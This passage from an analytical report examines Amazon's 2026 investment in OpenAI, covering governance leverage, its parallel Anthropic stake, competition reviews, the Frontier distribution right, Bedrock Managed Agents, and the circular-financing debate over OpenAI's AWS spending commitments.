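These roles let Amazon influence OpenAI without needing a vote. For example, Amazon could encourage OpenAI to move more work onto Trainium by offering lower prices, earlier delivery or help from its engineers. It could also decide how prominently to present OpenAI's models to AWS customers.

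Cloud companies can become important sellers of an AI company's models, as they have for Anthropic. Cloud marketplaces, not only AWS's, accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). OpenAI's models, apart from some open-weight ones, reached AWS only in April 2026, so Amazon has had little time to become similarly important to OpenAI's sales.

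OpenAI has alternatives, which limits Amazon's leverage. It has ordered almost twice as much computing from Azure as from AWS, and ChatGPT reaches users without Amazon's help. Amazon also depends on OpenAI, because it is building capacity partly for OpenAI and wants a famous customer for its Trainium chip. Amazon promoted the chip in its second-quarter results by naming Anthropic and OpenAI, "the two leading AI labs in the world", as customers.

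Money that an investor has promised but not yet paid can give it more influence than its shares do. For example, half of a $40 billion investment by SoftBank depended on OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement, which gave Microsoft considerable leverage over the terms, according to DeepLearning.AI. Amazon had similar leverage while the $35 billion was outstanding, because its commitment would have ended if the Joint Collaboration Agreement had ended. Amazon made the last payment in July, so it now owns more of OpenAI than it did in the spring but probably has less power to pressure the company by withholding money.

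### Amazon's investment in Anthropic

Amazon is also a large shareholder in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. By mid-2026 it had committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic and paid $18 billion of that, according to 张's summary of the press coverage. It paid $8 billion for convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and $10 billion for nonvoting preferred stock. Amazon bought all of that stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*.

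The remaining $15 billion comes from an agreement that Amazon described in its April filing. Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic stock and promised to provide up to $20 billion more. It also received an option to invest up to $5 billion in later funding rounds, and any amount it invested this way would count toward the $20 billion. Amazon probably used this option in full, since it bought $10 billion of stock that quarter.

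Anthropic can draw each part of the promised money only once AWS delivers an agreed amount of computing capacity, and Anthropic then decides whether to take it. In exchange, Amazon receives new convertible notes, or common stock if Anthropic has already gone public. The arrangement expires 30 months after a listing. Anthropic mostly chooses when Amazon pays, whereas Amazon could choose when to pay OpenAI, at least until the milestone or a listing.

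Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 for its planned IPO, provides more recent figures. Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic after the offering and a related private sale of shares, and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Both would hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes, while a company belonging to Anthropic's founders would have 50.1% of the votes. OpenAI also has Class N stock, but there it gives the Foundation control.

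| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by Amazon | $50 billion | $18 billion by mid-2026 |
| Still available from Amazon | Nothing under the February commitment | Up to $15 billion |
| Amazon's stake | About 6% | 14.7%, projected after the IPO |
| Amazon's votes | Not public, probably some | Generally none |
| Who controls the board or the votes | OpenAI Foundation | The founders' company |
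| Trainium capacity | About 2 gigawatts | Up to 5 gigawatts |
| Commitment to spend on AWS | $138 billion | At least $110 billion through April 2036 |

The Trainium figures come from Amazon (2026), which added that OpenAI's use of the chips would begin to increase in 2027. Anthropic, too, has important suppliers besides Amazon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the minimum for AWS is about 14% of that total.

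Amazon owns a larger percentage of Anthropic than of OpenAI, so counting only its shares, it would benefit if Anthropic won customers from OpenAI. If competition between the two moved $1 billion of value from OpenAI to Anthropic, Amazon would lose about $58 million on its OpenAI shares and gain $147 million on its Anthropic shares. But AWS earns money from both companies, and Amazon would gain most if both grew and bought more computing.

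The two investments also protect Amazon if its own models fail. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) calls such stakes "clear hedges" on the large technology companies' internal AI work. Siegler thought the stakes stopped short of control "only because that would actually raise red flags". Newsquawk notes that nonvoting stock has historically kept deals of this kind outside formal merger review.

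### Competition concerns

The main US study of such partnerships is a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025). It dates from January 2025, so it does not cover Amazon's investment in OpenAI. The staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained shares, some rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights, and that the AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds.

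The staff warned of three possible effects: cloud companies could learn sensitive technical and business information that others lack, AI developers could find it harder to switch suppliers, and rival developers could lose access to computing power and skilled engineers. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Amazon's access to AI developers' confidential information is a greater concern now than when the FTC's staff wrote their report. Amazon is building its own Nova models while planning data centers and chips for two competing developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and for that planning it needs to know roughly how much computing each will use and when. If employees who worked with OpenAI passed on its plans, Anthropic or Amazon's own model developers could benefit. Confidentiality agreements and separate teams can reduce this risk. Amazon and OpenAI have a nondisclosure agreement,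 but its terms are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how well it protects OpenAI.

Engineers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips before it runs well on Amazon's Trainium chips, and a developer that has done this work has a reason to stay. Long contracts also make leaving harder. But the Amazon deal made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, and OpenAI now has more suppliers to choose from than when Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider.

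**Access for rivals.** Capacity that Amazon reserves for OpenAI and Anthropic is not available to smaller developers. Amazon can answer that its investment also pays for new data centers and chips, and that it sells competing models. In the third quarter, it added models to Bedrock from developers including Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai. But offering customers many models does not guarantee that a new developer can get enough chips to train its own.

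Amazon also owns shares in both leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and an owner of two rivals may prefer that they avoid a price war, because they often win customers from each other. Amazon has no directors on either board, so it has no obvious way to make them compete less. It has more influence over how AWS prices and presents their models, and it might use that influence to favor the developer that earns it more.

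UK merger law is unusually relevant because it covers "material influence", which can fall well short of control. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK regulator, normally presumes that a shareholder with more than 25% of the votes has such influence, and it may examine stakes of 15% or more. It examines smaller stakes only in exceptional cases, when other factors point to influence.

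Business ties can help give an investor influence over a company. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, although Microsoft did not control the board. But it found that this influence had not grown into control, partly because OpenAI had come to rely less on Microsoft for computing, so there was no new merger to investigate. In November 2024 the CMA had decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic.

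The CMA's inquiry into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not get that far. The CMA ended it in September 2024 because Anthropic's UK revenue was too low, at no more than £70 million, and the companies' combined share of any relevant UK market was too small. The decision therefore provides little evidence about Amazon's influence.

The same obstacle would probably not prevent a UK review of the OpenAI deal. The UK revenue threshold has since risen to £100 million, but that is only about 1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The CMA would instead have to show that a stake of about 6%, combined with the AWS contracts, gave Amazon material influence. This would be difficult because OpenAI also relies on several other suppliers, unless the investment letter gives Amazon stronger rights than the public documents suggest.

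### Official action in 2026

No competition authority is publicly known to have challenged Amazon's purchase of OpenAI shares. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. CBS News reported in October that the investigation concerns possible violations of consumer protection law. It has no known connection to Amazon's stake.

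The blacked-out "Specified Regulatory Approval" in the commitment letter suggests that Amazon may have needed official approval to buy the shares. Amazon had received all its shares by July 31, so it had either obtained any such approval by then or not needed one. Even if the purchase was approved, the FTC could still examine later how Amazon uses its position as a supplier and distributor.

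## Reading the exclusive right to distribute Frontier

Amazon's exclusive right to distribute OpenAI's Frontier platform, which press reports on the deal often highlight, is narrower than many of them suggest. AWS had apparently not begun to use it by early December 2026. AWS sells OpenAI's models and offers a service for running agents on them, but neither depends on the Frontier right.

### What Frontier does

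An AI agent is a program that uses a model and tools, such as a database search or an email account, to carry out a task in several steps. Large companies often have agents from several suppliers, each with access to only part of the company's data. OpenAI (2026) launched Frontier on February 5, three weeks before the Amazon deal, as a single platform for managing these agents.

Suppose that a dishwasher manufacturer uses three agents to deal with faults, and a customer reports a leak:

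1. The service agent reads the complaint and looks up the purchase. Frontier connects the customer database to the factory's records, so the agent can also find out which batch the machine came from.
2. The diagnosis agent runs code that compares the batch's test results with 40 similar complaints. It finds that all the leaking machines have the same door seal.
3. The parts agent reserves a new seal and books a technician. It may spend up to $150 per customer without asking anyone, and it has no access to payment details.
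4. A manager decides whether to replace the seal in all 6,000 machines from the batch. The agents prepare the figures but have no permission to start a recall.
5. The technician reports what was actually wrong. The company uses the report to grade the diagnosis, and the agents keep the result for the next complaint.

Here Frontier provides the connections between databases, a place to run the code, the spending limit and a way to grade the work. The agents can come from the manufacturer, OpenAI or another software company. They can run on the manufacturer's own computers, in its cloud account or on systems that OpenAI hosts.

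OpenAI described a comparable real case in which agents searched simulation logs, internal documents and code to find out why hardware tests had failed. It said that finding the cause of a failure used to take about four hours and now took a few minutes, but it did not name the customer or explain how it measured the times.

The first companies to adopt Frontier included HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber. At the end of June, HP was extending it to customer service, software development and internal operations (Abdullahi, 2026, *HP Deploys OpenAI Frontier Enterprise AI Platform Across Global Operations*).

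### The wording of the right

Amazon and OpenAI announced in February that AWS would be the "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider" for Frontier. They have not published the contract, so outsiders have to infer what the right covers from this wording.

"Exclusive" means that OpenAI may not appoint a second company, such as Google Cloud, to distribute Frontier. The companies did not announce how long the exclusivity lasts, whether it applies worldwide or whether AWS has to reach a sales target to keep it.

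"Third-party" excludes OpenAI itself, so OpenAI can still sell Frontier directly to anyone, including a company that keeps all its data on AWS. VentureBeat described two ways to buy it, from OpenAI or through AWS. Microsoft is a third party in the ordinary sense, but it also has a license to OpenAI's products, and the published summaries do not show whether that license would let it sell Frontier.

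The word "cloud" limits the exclusivity to companies that rent out computing. Taken literally, it does not stop a consulting firm from reselling Frontier to its clients. OpenAI has many potential resellers, since about 2,500 companies belong to its partner network (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’*).

"Distribution" concerns who sells the product, not whose computers it runs on. In February, GeekWire reported that Frontier would stay on Microsoft's Azure even though AWS was to distribute it. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Secures AWS Distribution for Frontier Platform in $110B Multi-Cloud Deal*, customers who buy through AWS would run the models on Amazon Bedrock. Both can be true if the management software runs on Azure and the models run on Bedrock. The dishwasher manufacturer would then set its $150 limit on a page hosted on Azure,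 while its diagnosis agent would send model requests to Bedrock.

The exclusive right covers only Frontier. OpenAI's models, its coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Enterprise (the version of ChatGPT for large organizations) are separate products. What counts as Frontier may become less clear as OpenAI adds more products for agents. In July it introduced one for companies that want AI voice and chat agents in customer support and sales, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unveils Product to Hone AI Voice and Chat Agents* (2026). Unless the contract defines Frontier broadly, OpenAI could offer such a product through any cloud.

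### Two common errors

Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and OpenAI already had deals with Google Cloud and AWS before April 27, as Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Some readers of the news still concluded that AWS had become OpenAI's only outside cloud, a mistake that small omissions encourage. For example, Belkhit (2026), in *AWS Secures a Strategic Advantage Through Its Latest OpenAI Partnership Extension*, called AWS the "exclusive third-party cloud provider" for Frontier. Without the word "distribution", the phrase suggests that Frontier runs only on AWS, and a reader who also overlooks "for Frontier" will think that all of OpenAI's products do.

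The companies announced the right on February 27, before Amazon had paid anything, so Amazon did not obtain it by completing its investment. Thinking that it did is the other error, and an understandable one, because reports in August, such as the one on iXBT, mentioned the final payment and the exclusivity together.

The published part of the commitment letter does not make Amazon's exclusive right to distribute Frontier depend on payment. Amazon's obligation to invest the rest, however, would have ended if the Joint Collaboration Agreement had ended. An unpublished clause may have allowed OpenAI to withdraw the exclusivity if Amazon failed to pay, but even then the final payment would have preserved a right that Amazon already had.

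### How the Stateful Runtime Environment works

Frontier is for managing many agents across a company, while the Stateful Runtime Environment is for software developers building and running agents on AWS. The runtime is part of Amazon Bedrock, which also offers models from many other developers. In April the companies named the product Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, GeekWire reported.

The service has three main parts, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*. An OpenAI model decides what to do next. The harness, software that comes from Codex, gives the model the relevant information and carries out the actions it chooses. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS platform that also works with other companies' models, provides the computers the agent runs on by default.

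OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) lists what the service carries from one step to the next: memory and history, tool and workflow state, environment use, and identity and permissions. An agent that checks suppliers' invoices, for example, could use these when it finds on Monday that an invoice is $4,000 too high and a manager approves the difference on Thursday.

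1. **Identity and permissions.** Before the agent starts, the company gives it an AWS identity of its own. The agent may read invoices and orders, but may pay a disputed invoice only after a manager approves it.
2. **Memory and history.** On Monday the service saves the invoice, the original order and the agent's finding that they differ by $4,000.
3. **Tools and workflow.** The service also records that the agent has looked up the order and emailed the manager, and that the payment is waiting. Otherwise an agent that restarted after a fault might send the email again or pay twice.
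4. **Environment.** OpenAI does not explain this item, but it probably covers the files and programs the agent was using, such as a spreadsheet of the supplier's earlier prices.
5. **Resuming the work.** On Thursday the service gives the model the manager's answer together with the saved context. The model chooses the next action, and the harness carries it out if the agent's permissions allow it.
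6. **Logging.** The service logs every action, so an auditor can later check why the company paid the higher amount.

All requests to the model stay on Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026), published on April 28, confirmed earlier reports that the models behind the service would run on Amazon's infrastructure. This arrangement had made the service contentious with Microsoft.

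Developers could build all this themselves, and many have. AWS chief executive Matt Garman told the newsletter Stratechery that every customer had so far needed to connect models to its own data, applications and security systems. In the same interview, Sam Altman said that some things cannot be made to work reliably without a joint product. He also said he no longer saw the model and the harness as "entirely separable", though he agreed that this view suited OpenAI's interests. If he is right, a service built around OpenAI's own harness should perform better than a general-purpose one using the same model, but neither company offered a comparison to show this.

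### What the companies had delivered by December 2026

The February announcement promised the runtime "in the next few months". A limited preview came out two months later, but the finished product was still not available in December.

| Date in 2026 | What became available |
|---|---|
| February 5 | Frontier, for a limited number of customers |
| April 28 | OpenAI's models, Codex and Managed Agents on Bedrock, all in limited preview |
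| June 1 | The models and Codex on Bedrock, for general use |
| November 9 | ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for business software |
| By December 1 | Managed Agents in public preview; OpenAI's cybersecurity models on Bedrock for eligible customers |

GPT-5.5 was the best OpenAI model on Bedrock at the April launch, according to OpenAI (2026). The Context's *OpenAI puts its models on AWS to open a door* (2026) reported the general release in June. By November the selection included three versions of GPT-5.6, three of GPT-6 and one of GPT-6.1, all also available to Canadian organizations, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds cross-Region OpenAI model access for Canadian organizations* (2026).

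There is no public sign that AWS has started to sell Frontier. Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's announcement of December 1, which covered ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, Managed Agents and the cybersecurity models. Neither the summary nor Haranas's November list of OpenAI's marketplace products includes Frontier. AWS could still be selling Frontier to a few large companies under private contracts, but if so, OpenAI and AWS would have had an obvious reason to mention it at re:Invent, Amazon's annual cloud conference, where they presented their other joint products.

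The companies have not published sales or customer numbers for Frontier on AWS or for Managed Agents. OpenAI (2026) announced on December 1 that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's in their first six months there. Because that growth started from near zero, it does not show whether OpenAI's sales on Bedrock are large.

JPMorgan Chase uses the cybersecurity models on Bedrock to test its own defenses. To attract other customers, OpenAI is offering up to $25 million in AWS credits to companies in essential services, enough for 500 customers at $50,000 each. Salesforce has praised Managed Agents on the AWS product page, but its testimonial does not show how much it uses the product.

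Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract in April to let OpenAI serve all its products from any cloud. Frontier therefore no longer has to run on Azure, though OpenAI is not known to have moved it. The amendment did not change AWS's exclusivity, because Amazon was not a party to it and it could not cancel what OpenAI had promised AWS.

### The custom models for Amazon's products

The February package also included customized OpenAI models for Amazon's customer-facing products. Amazon's teams could, for example, adapt a model to answer shoppers' questions. The companies did not name any products, and GeekWire noted that the filing does not mention Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant.

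By December neither company had announced a product that uses a custom model. AWS's head of AI, Matt Wood, said in September that AWS had worked with OpenAI "on model training" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic Pricing’*). He may have meant the custom models, but he went on to talk about the harness for Managed Agents, so the training may have been for that product instead. AWS engineers also use OpenAI's Codex to write internal software, but that doesn't require a custom model.

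### What the Frontier right is worth

The exclusive right to distribute Frontier is probably worth little to Amazon now, and less than it seemed to be worth in February. Microsoft's exclusivity then kept OpenAI's APIs off other clouds, so Frontier and the runtime would have given AWS something Google could not offer. The April amendment let AWS sell the models themselves, but it also let AWS's competitors sell them.

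Google Cloud and OpenAI announced on October 21 that the models and Codex would be available on Google Cloud within weeks (KSL, *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*). Oracle's US customers can also buy access to OpenAI's API and Codex. AWS still had a head start of several months. Colleen Kapase, OpenAI's head of partnerships, told Haranas in November that the Google business was only beginning, with a few pilot customers.

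Whether a cloud company can sell a product matters largely because big customers often promise the company a minimum amount of spending over several years. Purchases through its marketplace can count toward that minimum. Suppose a retailer has promised to spend $10 million with Google Cloud this year and is going to fall $1 million short. It can spend that $1 million on OpenAI's models, but not on Frontier. If it wanted $1 million of Frontier, it would have to spend that money on top of the $10 million, whether it bought from OpenAI or AWS.

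A retailer with the same shortfall at AWS could cover it by buying Frontier, provided that AWS sells Frontier and counts the purchase, as it does for ChatGPT Enterprise. The right is therefore most useful for selling more to existing AWS customers. It gives the Google customer little reason to switch, because that customer can buy Frontier directly from OpenAI and leave its data where it is, since OpenAI designed Frontier to work with systems on several clouds.

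Companies can also do without Frontier by using OpenAI's models on Google Cloud's own platform for agents or by using Managed Agents on AWS. AWS may even have less interest in promoting Frontier because it helped build Managed Agents and runs that whole service. In the February press release, Andy Jassy of Amazon praised the runtime and OpenAI's choice of Trainium chips, but did not mention Frontier.

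The right would become more valuable if Frontier became the standard way to manage agents. A company that had stored the permissions, memories and test results of several hundred agents in Frontier would find it expensive to leave, and AWS would be the only cloud company that could sell it more of the product. If customers who bought through AWS also ran their models on Bedrock, AWS would earn money from that usage and from the databases and storage the agents need. OpenAI could prevent much of this by building Frontier's main functions into ChatGPT Enterprise. The exclusivity does not cover ChatGPT Enterprise unless the unpublished contract defines Frontier by its functions instead of its name.

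## Following the money that OpenAI spends at Amazon

OpenAI has promised to spend $138 billion at AWS, almost three times what Amazon invested in OpenAI. Some of Amazon's money will therefore come back to it as revenue, an arrangement that critics call circular financing.

### What OpenAI is buying

The original $38 billion contract runs for seven years and the $100 billion expansion for eight. The expansion includes about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, which OpenAI will start using in growing amounts in 2027.

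Data center companies measure capacity in gigawatts, or billions of watts, because the electricity supply limits how many chips they can run. If each chip, with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, 2 gigawatts can run about 1.3 million chips. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a gigawatt of them is worth more.

Two gigawatts is a large addition for OpenAI, which had about 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). AWS added roughly 3.8 gigawatts in 12 months, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), so 2 gigawatts is about half a year's construction at that rate.

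Of the two generations of the chip that OpenAI will use, Trainium3 is already running customers' work. Amazon expects Trainium4 to improve on it in these respects:

- It will be six times as fast at calculations in FP4, a format that stores each number in only four bits and gives up some precision for speed.
- It will have four times the memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which a chip can read a model's stored numbers.
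- It will have twice as much high-bandwidth memory, so about half as many chips can hold the same model.

Many tasks will speed up by less than six times. A chip generating an answer for one user spends much of its time reading the model from memory, and faster calculation does not shorten that time.

OpenAI has ordered capacity on a chip that Amazon has yet to deliver. Amazon disclosed in its April 10-Q that the expansion "includes contractual obligations related to the performance of AWS chips", but did not describe them. They probably require the chips to reach an agreed speed or reliability. OpenAI may be able to delay or reduce its $100 billion in purchases if the chips fall short.

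### How long Amazon's $50 billion would last

If OpenAI spreads its spending evenly, it will pay AWS about $5.4 billion a year under the original contract and $12.5 billion a year under the expansion. Amazon's $50 billion would cover 2.8 years of these combined payments.

Spending will probably start more slowly than that because OpenAI gets the capacity in stages. The table compares even spending with a hypothetical schedule in which most of the spending comes late.

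| Period | Even spending | Total so far | Late spending | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to December 2026 | $16.8 billion | $16.8 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 2027 | $17.9 billion | $34.7 billion | $10 billion | $12 billion |
| 2028 | $17.9 billion | $52.6 billion | $15 billion | $27 billion |
| 2029 | $17.9 billion | $70.5 billion | $20 billion | $47 billion |
| 2030 | $17.9 billion | $88.5 billion | $23 billion | $70 billion |
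| 2031 | $17.9 billion | $106.4 billion | $24 billion | $94 billion |
| 2032 | $17.0 billion | $123.4 billion | $24 billion | $118 billion |
| 2033 to early 2034 | $14.6 billion | $138 billion | $20 billion | $138 billion |

OpenAI will have paid AWS $50 billion by November 2028 if it spends at an even rate, or by early 2030 if more of the spending comes late. In the second case, Amazon's investment covers about four years of purchases.

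However, OpenAI can also spend Amazon's money on things other than AWS, such as salaries or another company's cloud. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, and at that rate $50 billion would last less than 14 months. On the late schedule, Amazon's cash would be gone long before the largest AWS bills arrived, and OpenAI would have to pay them with later revenue or other investors' money. Late spending therefore makes the deal less circular but riskier for Amazon.

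On either schedule, the $50 billion covers 36% of what OpenAI has agreed to buy, and OpenAI must get the other $88 billion elsewhere.

### OpenAI's revenue, losses and commitments

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked in June 2026, show a net loss of about $38.5 billion, up from $5.1 billion in 2024, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Fortune (2026) reported an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion. Both losses are far larger than the $8 billion that IFR gave in February, which may have measured cash spent. The operating loss is the better guide to whether OpenAI can pay its suppliers, because the net loss includes items from outside its ordinary business.

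| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.8 billion | $2.37 |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | $1.60 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion, adjusted | $1.50 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion, adjusted | $1.09 |

The quarterly figures come from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The adjusted losses exclude the shares OpenAI gives its employees as pay. These cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), and including them raises the loss to about $1.35 per dollar of revenue. That is still an improvement on 2025, but a smaller one than the table shows.

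OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that this was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told them a month before. The higher figure may have been a target for the end of the year.

OpenAI projected that from 2026 to 2030 it would spend $278 billion more cash than it took in, according to a Financial Times report cited by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

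AWS is only one of OpenAI's many suppliers. In November 2025, OpenAI put its computing commitments at up to $1.4 trillion over eight years, Fortune (2025) reported. The AWS expansion of February would raise that to $1.5 trillion if nothing else changed, and AWS's share would be about 9%. The venture investor Tunguz arrived at a lower total of $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035. He estimated that OpenAI would need revenue of $577 billion in 2029 to support that year's spending of $173 billion, assuming that computing takes up only 30% of revenue. If OpenAI spent 60%, it would need about $288 billion, still almost six times its annualized revenue in September.

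### The charge of circular financing

Suppose a cloud company invests $100 million in a startup, which spends all of it on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company records $100 million in revenue and also owns shares in the startup. But it has only recovered its own money, less the cost of running the computers, and no outside customer has paid for anything. An investor who looked only at the revenue would overestimate demand.

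The investor Charles Fitzgerald made an early version of this criticism in December 2025, when he suggested that Amazon's money would help OpenAI pay for its $38 billion contract. Two months later, the companies announced the investment and a much larger order on the same day.

The criticism is most persuasive when critics consider both companies' finances. OpenAI's order makes AWS's future sales look larger, which helps Amazon justify building more data centers. Amazon's investment supports OpenAI's valuation, which helps OpenAI raise more money and order more computing. Each company can point to the other as evidence of demand. In a text that Amazon published, Jassy wrote that Amazon was not investing about $200 billion in 2026 "on a hunch". He gave OpenAI's commitment as an example, though a critic would answer that Amazon was helping to pay for it.

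This criticism is not an allegation of fraud, and Amazon disclosed both the investment and the order. But if OpenAI's customers never pay enough to cover its costs, Amazon could lose the value of its stake in OpenAI and much of the revenue it expected, and at the same time be left with chips it had bought for OpenAI. The cost of the chips would be harder to recover than the cost of the data centers. Amazon expects chips to last five or six years and data centers more than 30, so other customers could use the buildings for decades.

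A well-known precedent comes from the telecoms boom around 2000, when equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to new telephone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. This practice is called vendor financing. Lucent, for example, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar. The equipment makers' sales rose until investors stopped funding the new companies, many of which had too few paying customers. When Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, Lucent lost a customer that also owed it money.

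Unlike Lucent, Amazon bought shares instead of making a loan, so OpenAI has no debt to Amazon that could push it into bankruptcy. But if OpenAI did go bankrupt, lenders would be repaid before Amazon received anything. Lucent could record a sale when it delivered equipment, whether or not anyone used it. Amazon records most cloud revenue as it provides the service, so OpenAI's orders do not count as sales years in advance. Amazon is also profitable enough to survive the loss of its whole investment.

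### How the companies can answer

Amazon can reply that it is selling real computing power and that customers are using it. In October, Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That pace is about 2.3 million chips a year. He had said in July that demand would exceed AWS's capacity through 2027 (CRN, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). Customers have already reserved much of AWS's capacity for 2027 and some for 2028, according to Futurum Group's *Amazon Q2 2026* (2026).

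This is good evidence that the data centers are not standing empty. It is weaker evidence that demand will last, because the reservations probably include those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both received money from Amazon. A customer can also use a lot of computing while losing money on it.

OpenAI's purchases can explain only a small part of AWS's growth so far. The original $38 billion contract averages about $1.4 billion a quarter. If OpenAI had been spending at that rate in the third quarter of 2026, it would have provided 3% of AWS's $46 billion revenue and about a tenth of the increase from a year earlier. OpenAI's much larger spending on Trainium had not yet begun. This answers the criticism of the OpenAI deal but not of Amazon's AI investments as a whole, because Anthropic may well account for more of the growth.

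OpenAI's own customers are the companies' best answer. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. 金融界 cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that sales to businesses doubled during the quarter and now bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue. Demand is also growing at Amazon Bedrock, where Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much as a year before, Amazon reported in October. Most of these customers do not depend on Amazon for money.

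But customers still pay OpenAI much less than its services and research cost. In the third quarter, revenue covered 48% of its costs, excluding stock pay, up from 40% in the second. Price cuts also contributed to the growth, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Dina. Lower prices bring in customers, but some might leave if OpenAI later had to raise prices to make a profit.

OpenAI also has sources of cash other than Amazon. Amazon accounted for 41% of the $122 billion that investors had committed by March, and investors other than Amazon and Nvidia accounted for $42 billion. That $42 billion includes an undisclosed amount from Microsoft, which is also a supplier. OpenAI's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $22.4 billion, counting the $5.7 billion that Sacra gives for the first quarter. This revenue could pay an average year's AWS bill, but only if OpenAI used investors' money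 for its other bills.

### What the AWS backlog includes

AWS's order backlog is the value of services that customers have contracted for but AWS has not yet provided. If a customer signs a ten-year contract for $10 billion and uses $800 million of services in the first year, the remaining $9.2 billion stays in the backlog. The backlog therefore measures future sales, not money received.

Amazon has not disclosed how much of the backlog comes from OpenAI, but the announced contracts give a rough upper limit. The table shows what OpenAI's share would be if the backlog included the full $138 billion and OpenAI had used none of it.

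| Date | AWS backlog | OpenAI's share, at most |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | $200 billion | None from these contracts |
| March 31, 2026 | $364 billion | 38% |
| June 30, 2026 | $496 billion | 28% |
| September 30, 2026 | $578 billion | 24% |

The June figure comes from Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*, and the latest figure comes from *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* by 鲍 (2026). OpenAI's share is probably a little lower than the table shows, because OpenAI has been using AWS since November 2025. But it could be higher if OpenAI signed its newest AWS agreement, whose size is unknown, by the end of September.

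OpenAI accounted for much of the backlog's growth at first. The backlog rose by $164 billion between September 2025 and March 2026, and OpenAI's two contracts were worth $138 billion. It rose by $132 billion in the following quarter, probably mostly because of Anthropic's commitment of at least $110 billion, announced in April. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic could account for as much as 43% of the September backlog.

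Trainium depends even more on OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of April, customers had committed to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). If OpenAI's $100 billion and Anthropic's $110 billion were entirely for Trainium, they would make up over 90% of that sum. Some of their spending is probably for other services, but Amazon has still invested in both of its largest known Trainium customers.

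Other large cloud providers also rely on AI developers. According to a comparison by Tunguz, Microsoft had a backlog of $678 billion in the second quarter and Google Cloud had one of $514 billion. Both were larger than AWS's backlog, although AWS had more revenue than Google Cloud. Tunguz attributed the difference to AI developers and noted that much of Microsoft's backlog came from OpenAI.

The backlog is a poor early warning of trouble at OpenAI. Amazon says in its 10-Q that the timing of its revenue depends on how much customers use, and that revenue can continue past the original contract term. If OpenAI slowed its purchases without canceling them, the unused part would stay in the backlog, and the total might look healthier than if OpenAI had used the services on time.

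### What would show that the worry is justified

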